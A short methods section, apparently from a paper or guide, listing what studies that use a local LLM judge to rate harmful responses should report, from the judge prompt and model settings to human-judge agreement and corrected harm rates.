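
### What a paper should report

Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics, and Calderon and colleagues' covers the annotators. For a study with a local judge, a reader needs:

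- the definition of harm, the full judge prompt, and the rule for turning outputs into labels
- the exact weights, precision, chat template, inference software and settings
- the number of responses without a label for each model, and how the study counted them
- how the researcher chose the responses people read, with any sampling weights
- who the annotators were, what they could see, and how often they agreed before settling disagreements
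- a table of human labels against judge labels for each model, with recall, specificity and their intervals
- the raw rate and the corrected rate, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes
- whether the correction used separate human labels for each model or shared ones, and the evidence for sharing them

Publishing the individual labels as well would let other researchers try a different correction or a newer judge without paying people to read the responses again. If the responses are too dangerous to release, the labels can still be published with an identifier and the judge's probability for each response. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
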